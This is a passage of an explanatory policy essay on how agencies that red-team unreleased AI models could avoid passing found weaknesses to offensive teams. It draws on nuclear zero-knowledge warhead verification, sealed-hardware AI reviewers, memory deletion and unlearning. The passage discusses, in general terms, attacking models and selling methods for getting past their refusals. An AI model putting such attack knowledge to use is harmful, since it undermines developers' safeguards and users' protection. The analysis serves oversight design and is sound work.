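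Offensive operations are secret, so *inspection* would require a cleared official who can read both teams' logs. The official would need to belong to another body, because the FBI's filter showed the risk of letting an agency decide for itself which searches count.

An agency does worst on the *right to complain*. Prince Jefri knew that KPMG had changed sides, and he could sue. A developer usually has neither that knowledge nor, under the June executive order, the right to sue. It does have a motive to complain, because the target of an attack can learn a trick from it that also works on the developer's model. Lee and colleagues point out that two firms with the same owner won't sue each other over a leak, so a regulator has to step in. The same is true of two teams in one agency.

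A developer would also take a risk by complaining if it had to say which weakness it thought the agency had used. American courts have solved a similar problem for lawyers who act against a former client. *Attorney Conflicts of Interest* (Steinberg and Sharpe, 1990) explains that if the two cases are closely related, the court presumes that the lawyer learned relevant secrets, because the client would have to reveal them to prove it. An inspector could likewise presume that the testers learned something useful about any closely related model, and examine the barrier instead of asking for proof.

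### The best case for internal barriers

Defenders of barriers inside an agency can argue that the KPMG standard, which requires no real risk of a leak, is too strict there. The prince and Brunei could each have hired other accountants, but a government has few AI specialists, and splitting them between two agencies would weaken both. A barrier that stops nine leaks in ten may be well worth having, even though a court would have rejected it for KPMG.

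They can also point out that the shekel study found that barriers worked between firms with a strong incentive to share information. An intelligence agency has stronger tools than a bank because it can ban phones from a room, monitor messages and have staff prosecuted for talking. A review of up to 30 days may involve only a handful of testers, which is closer in size to Attwood's team of three than to KPMG's 168 people.

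The best argument for a barrier between teams is that it changes what someone has to do to break the rule. Without a barrier, an analyst's findings can end up in an attack through an ordinary conversation between colleagues. A barrier means that somebody has to hold a forbidden meeting, send a forbidden message or open a forbidden file, and an inspector can look for that. It also helps honest attackers, who can show that they had no contact with the testers if someone asks where an exploit came from.

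This is a good argument for building the barrier, but a weaker one for trusting it without checking that it works. German banks also had rules, separate desks and a regulator, yet their traders still seem to have learned news about borrowers. An agency that wants developers to rely on its barrier could let a cleared outsider choose when to plant false weaknesses, and tell the developers how many crossed the barrier.

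## Restricting what is learned in the first place

Barriers between teams have to stop people who already know a secret from passing it on. An agency could avoid that problem by arranging its reviews so that none of its staff learn how a model fails. Limits on how people use knowledge are hard to enforce, so this approach limits access instead. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on such arrangements for decades, because arms inspectors need to check warheads without learning how to build them.

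### Inspections that show only pass or fail

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some of its warheads. Foreign inspectors want to be sure that each container holds a real warhead, but the host can't let them see the design. The host can instead let them use a device that measures the object and shows only whether it passed. Arms control experts call this an *information barrier*, although it separates inspectors from a measurement rather than one team from another.

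In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom describe such a device, which they developed together. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that depend on its mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights). The device uses these rays to calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, but shows only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. The developers tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the two teams never discussed anything during the project that could help someone build one.

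The drawback of thresholds is that once the two sides agree on one, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper. Comparing each warhead with a trusted example is a stricter test, but a conventional device would have to handle detailed information about the design.

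Either way, the device holds the secret for a while. The host must be sure the device won't leak it, and the inspectors must be sure the host hasn't rigged the device. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, argue that the barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the device. Its chips are likely to contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, which are too small to check with X-rays.

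Kowitt and colleagues built a device from about 500 resistors, transistors and other simple parts that an inspector can examine one by one. The device counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. The detector's raw signal, which might contain secrets, reaches only 15 parts. The researchers concede that somebody could swap a part in the factory or in transit, and that they haven't worked out how to check the detector and its cables.

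### A result the inspector could have predicted

*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2014 technical report by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposes a method that avoids measuring the secret. It adapts the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic procedure for convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else.

The 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If both totals are 50,037, Bob knows that the bags match, but he can't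 tell whether each held 37 marbles or 237. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left it unchecked.

The warhead method replaces the random marbles with a chosen number of neutrons. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

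1. The inspector picks a reference warhead that she has reason to trust, such as one from a missile in service.
2. Both sides agree on the total that each detector should show at the end, say 1,000. A detector would also show this total if it started empty and nothing stood in the neutron beam.
3. With no inspector present, the host measures how many neutrons reach each detector through a warhead of this type. It then preloads fresh detectors with enough neutrons to make up the difference.
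4. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.
5. The host exposes each warhead to the beam, and both sides count the results.

The numbers below are invented. The fake in the last column lets too many neutrons through in the middle.

| Detector | Neutrons through a real warhead | Preload | Total for a real warhead | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
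| Middle | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Right | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A real warhead gives 1,000 everywhere, plus or minus random variation of about 32 (√1,000). The inspector could have simulated that result on her own, including the random variation, so she learns nothing about the design from it. The fake's total of 1,150 is 150 too high, almost five times the usual variation. The detectors record neutrons as visible bubbles and contain no electronics, which leaves less for either side to tamper with.

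The random choice in step 4 stops the host from preparing detectors that suit a fake. Suppose there are n objects, one of which is the reference warhead and the rest fakes. The host secretly makes n − 1 sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The inspector will pair them all correctly by chance with probability 1/n. If she doesn't, the mismatch still goes unnoticed with some probability, at most β. The host's chance of getting away with it is therefore at most

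1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β.

With ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19 percent. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7 percent.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. When the pattern matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random variation. The detectors clearly exposed three of the four altered patterns. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that a matching pattern would produce by chance about 1 percent of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or more tests.

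The protection depends on the test going well. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from the US government's Sandia laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues warn that any failed test reveals part of the preload. In the extreme case, if nobody turns on the beam, the detectors in the table show 700, 450 and 200, and the inspector can subtract these from 1,000 to get the warhead's profile. Repeated tests can also reveal small errors. If a slight misalignment raises one detector's total by ten, random variation would hide the increase in a single test, but averaging about 90 tests would reveal it by reducing that variation to about a third of the increase.

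Marleau and colleagues add that the method proves only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a trusted reference warhead at every inspection, and someone has to guard it between inspections.

### Why searches for weaknesses rarely fit

The warhead method works because the host already knows the secret and can prepare detectors that cancel it out. In a review of an unreleased model, the developer doesn't know what the analyst will find, so it can't prepare a way to hide it. The analyst also has no trusted example to compare the model with, because no model is known to have no weaknesses.

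The two sides would also have to agree on their questions in advance. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a buyer who wants a forklift and asks for proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds while using little fuel. The proof is sound, but he receives an elephant, because he hadn't thought to ask how much water it needed each day. A tester limited to a fixed list of questions for a model would likewise miss the weaknesses nobody had thought of, and finding those is the main reason for hiring her.

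A more basic difference is that an arms inspector hopes for a pass, which reveals nothing, while a tester looks for failures, which reveal information.

Restricting what the agency learns does suit some narrower jobs. After the developer fixes the model, a sealed test could run 1,000 versions of the long repair job and report only whether the model refused them all. The agency could also compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the developer released the same model it submitted for review. But if the agency is allowed to choose new questions after each answer, the answers could together describe the weakness, as the ten yes-or-no answers about the switches would have done.

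### Selling a secret without showing it

An open-ended search needs a reviewer who can look at everything. Economists have studied a similar problem in the sale of ideas. Suppose a freelance researcher has found a way past a model's refusals and wants to sell it to the developer. The developer won't pay until it knows the method, but once it knows, it can fix the model without paying. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and it is now called *Arrow's disclosure paradox*.

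The researcher could ask the developer to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Stephenson and colleagues object that enforcing one is slow and uncertain because, in principle, the researcher would have to monitor every possible use of what the developer had learned. An agency has the same difficulty with its analyst.

"NDAI Agreements" proposes that the buyer and seller of a secret send AI agents to negotiate inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer chip that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Outsiders can check this signature, called an *attestation*, to confirm that the chip is running the agreed program. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent before they bargain. If they agree, the program releases the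 secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

In their model, the agents split the gain from a deal equally. Suppose the trick is worth $100,000 to the developer, and the researcher could earn $40,000 from it elsewhere. The deal gains them $60,000, so the researcher gets $70,000, which is the $40,000 plus half the gain, and the developer keeps $30,000. Without protection, the researcher would reveal nothing, earn the $40,000 elsewhere and leave the developer's model unrepaired.

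Unlike a human buyer, the buyer's agent can examine the secret fully and then lose all knowledge of it. An agency could use the same arrangement to review models. The developer doesn't want the agency to learn how its model fails, and the agency may not want the developer to see its best methods of attack. The agency's AI reviewer would run on the sealed chip and use those methods to attack the model. It would then send the details of any weakness to the developer and an agreed summary, such as "serious weakness found", to the agency. Afterwards the program would delete the reviewer's working copy. The developer would still learn something about the agency's methods from the weaknesses they exposed.

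### Using a model as the trusted party

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue more generally for letting a model handle secrets that two parties won't show each other. Cryptographers can already compute many things on hidden data, but the task has to be precisely defined, and large tasks take a great deal of computation. A language model can handle a vaguely defined task. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company doesn't want to reveal its code. They agree on a model and a prompt, and allow the model to answer only "YES" or "NO".

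This requires that the model keep nothing from one task to the next, that the system control what goes in and out in a way both parties can check, and that the model be honest and good enough at the job. Shumailov and colleagues accept that the resulting guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because nobody can turn a phrase like "stored in a way that would endanger the customer" into an exact mathematical statement and prove that the model applied it correctly.

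A model running on sealed hardware can still reveal the secret in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, therefore trained models to resist questions designed to extract secrets. They also had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if it revealed too much. They made every answer take the same time to generate, because someone timing a longer answer could guess, for example, how many items two secret lists had in common. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points in the models' scores on other tasks.

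In the tests, the system had a list of the secret items before it started. An agency couldn't list a weakness that its reviewer hadn't found yet. A short fixed menu of summaries would be safer than free text, though much less informative.

The agents also have to know when it's safe to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the seller of an invention and measured how much of the invention each model revealed. The researchers varied what the models learned about the hardware, though none of the hardware was sealed.

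| What the selling agent learned | Average disclosure (0 = nothing, 1 = everything) |
|---|---|
| It was not in sealed hardware | 0.30 |
| It was in sealed hardware, according to the prompt | 0.45 |
| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The same, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had with only the prompt's claim of safety, but three revealed less. That unsupported claim alone increased disclosure by almost half on average. A model can't inspect the chip it runs on, so a dishonest operator could falsely tell it that it was safe. The developer and the agency, not their agents, should therefore check the attestation before loading any secrets.

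### Context, notes and weights

Whether an AI reviewer can forget information depends on where it stores that information. An AI in the analyst's role could store the trick with the repair job in three places.

A model's *context* is the text it is working on, such as the conversation so far and the files it has opened. Reading a file doesn't change the model. Once the operator clears the context after a task, the model is the same as before, provided that no log or temporary copy survives. Shumailov and colleagues warn that the specialised AI chips of early 2025 had no built-in way to guarantee that no such copy survived, so operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on between tasks.

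Many AI agents also keep *stored notes*, which are ordinary records that they can consult in later tasks. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, recommends that users be able to read an agent's memories, delete them and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent be unable to edit them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, built a filter that lets an assistant use sensitive information in the current conversation but keeps that conversation out of its stored memory. The 15 people who tried it described it as easier to use and trust than deleting memories afterwards. Their responses don't show how often the filter misses sensitive information.

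Deleting notes works only if the operator knows about every copy. Copies can end up where nobody planned, as when OpenAI agents left notes in a shared storage service in July 2026. Sealed hardware has an advantage because outsiders can check before the review that the program cannot write a copy anywhere else.

The third place is the model's *weights*, if someone trains it on the transcripts. Deleting the transcripts then does not remove what the model learned from them. Researchers have developed methods of *unlearning*, which alter a trained model to remove the influence of particular data. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes partial progress, including exact unlearning in some recommender systems, which suggest products or films, and selective unlearning in language models. But it warns that traces may survive in related things the model has learned, and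 that people still need ways to check whether unlearning has worked.

This test is difficult for the same reason it was difficult with the students who forgot word lists when told to. A model that can't describe the trick when asked may still try long tasks first when it attacks another model. An agency therefore should not treat unlearning as deletion unless it has compared the altered model with one that never saw the transcripts.

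An operator that saved a copy of the model from before the training can delete the trained version and go back to that copy. This removes everything the model learned from the transcripts, along with anything useful it learned afterwards. The operator can therefore undo the learning, provided it can find every later copy. This may well be impractical for a model that has spent a year learning from permitted and restricted material together, because the operator would lose too much useful learning.

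### Asking a model to act as if it didn't know

An agency might prefer to leave the transcripts in the model's context and tell it to ignore them. There is good reason to be wary of this simulated ignorance, because a language model generates each word from everything in its context, including the transcripts it was told to ignore.

However, the agency can measure how well the instruction works on the model, which it cannot do with the analyst. It can give one copy of the model the transcripts and tell it to ignore them, give another copy no transcripts, and have both attack the same target many times. Suppose the copy with the transcripts starts with a long task in 50 of 200 runs, and the copy without them does so in 20. That gap of 15 percentage points is about four times what chance would usually produce, so the transcripts are still influencing the copy that has them. If the two copies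 behave alike, the agency has some evidence that the instruction works, at least for that target and that kind of choice, though 200 runs could miss a small influence.

The test also shows why an agency would rarely need an AI system to pretend not to know something. The agency can give the offensive work to the second copy, which does not know what is in the transcripts.

### What a sealed review still gives away

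A one-word result can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Announcing only that its scientists had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Similarly, an agency's offensive staff can infer from "serious weakness found" that similar foreign models are probably worth attacking. The developer could ask for the summary to go only to officials who have no part in choosing targets. This would bring back a barrier between people, but it would only have to contain one sentence rather than three weeks of experience.

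Somebody also has to trust the hardware. Duddu and He assume that the chip's manufacturer is honest, and leave aside attacks that infer secrets from physical signs such as power use. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among chips from several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has an independent chance p of getting caught, and detection costs each of them a penalty C, their final formula says that stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

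k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ÷ (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and a penalty of $1 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth $1 million, and three can hold one worth $21 million. This reasoning suits companies that care about money, but it is less reassuring when the possible thief is an intelligence agency, which may be very good at breaking into chips and has little reason to fear a fine. Kowitt and colleagues' device only had to count neutrons, so they could build it from 500 resistors and transistors instead of complicated chips, but a language model can't run on hardware that simple.

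The last difficulty is that people have to understand a weakness to repair it. This matters little for the model itself, because the developer repairs it and can receive the full details. The agency may also need the details if other government departments already use a similar model and have to protect themselves before the repair is ready. Someone at the agency would then learn the method, and the purpose limit would again depend on what that person did with it.

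An agency whose staff saw only summaries would also become worse at judging those summaries. In 2010 Norwegian officials played the inspectors in a practice inspection at a British nuclear weapons site. Their hosts would not tell them how the containers were built, so they couldn't assess the seals or the radiation detector. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and never worked out a suitable inspection strategy. Analysts who had never seen a model fail would have similar trouble telling a thorough AI reviewer from a careless one. They could practise on older models whose weaknesses are already public, and check whether the AI reviewer finds those weaknesses too. This would preserve much of their skill without giving them restricted findings, although it would be a weaker test of how well the reviewer finds new kinds of weakness.
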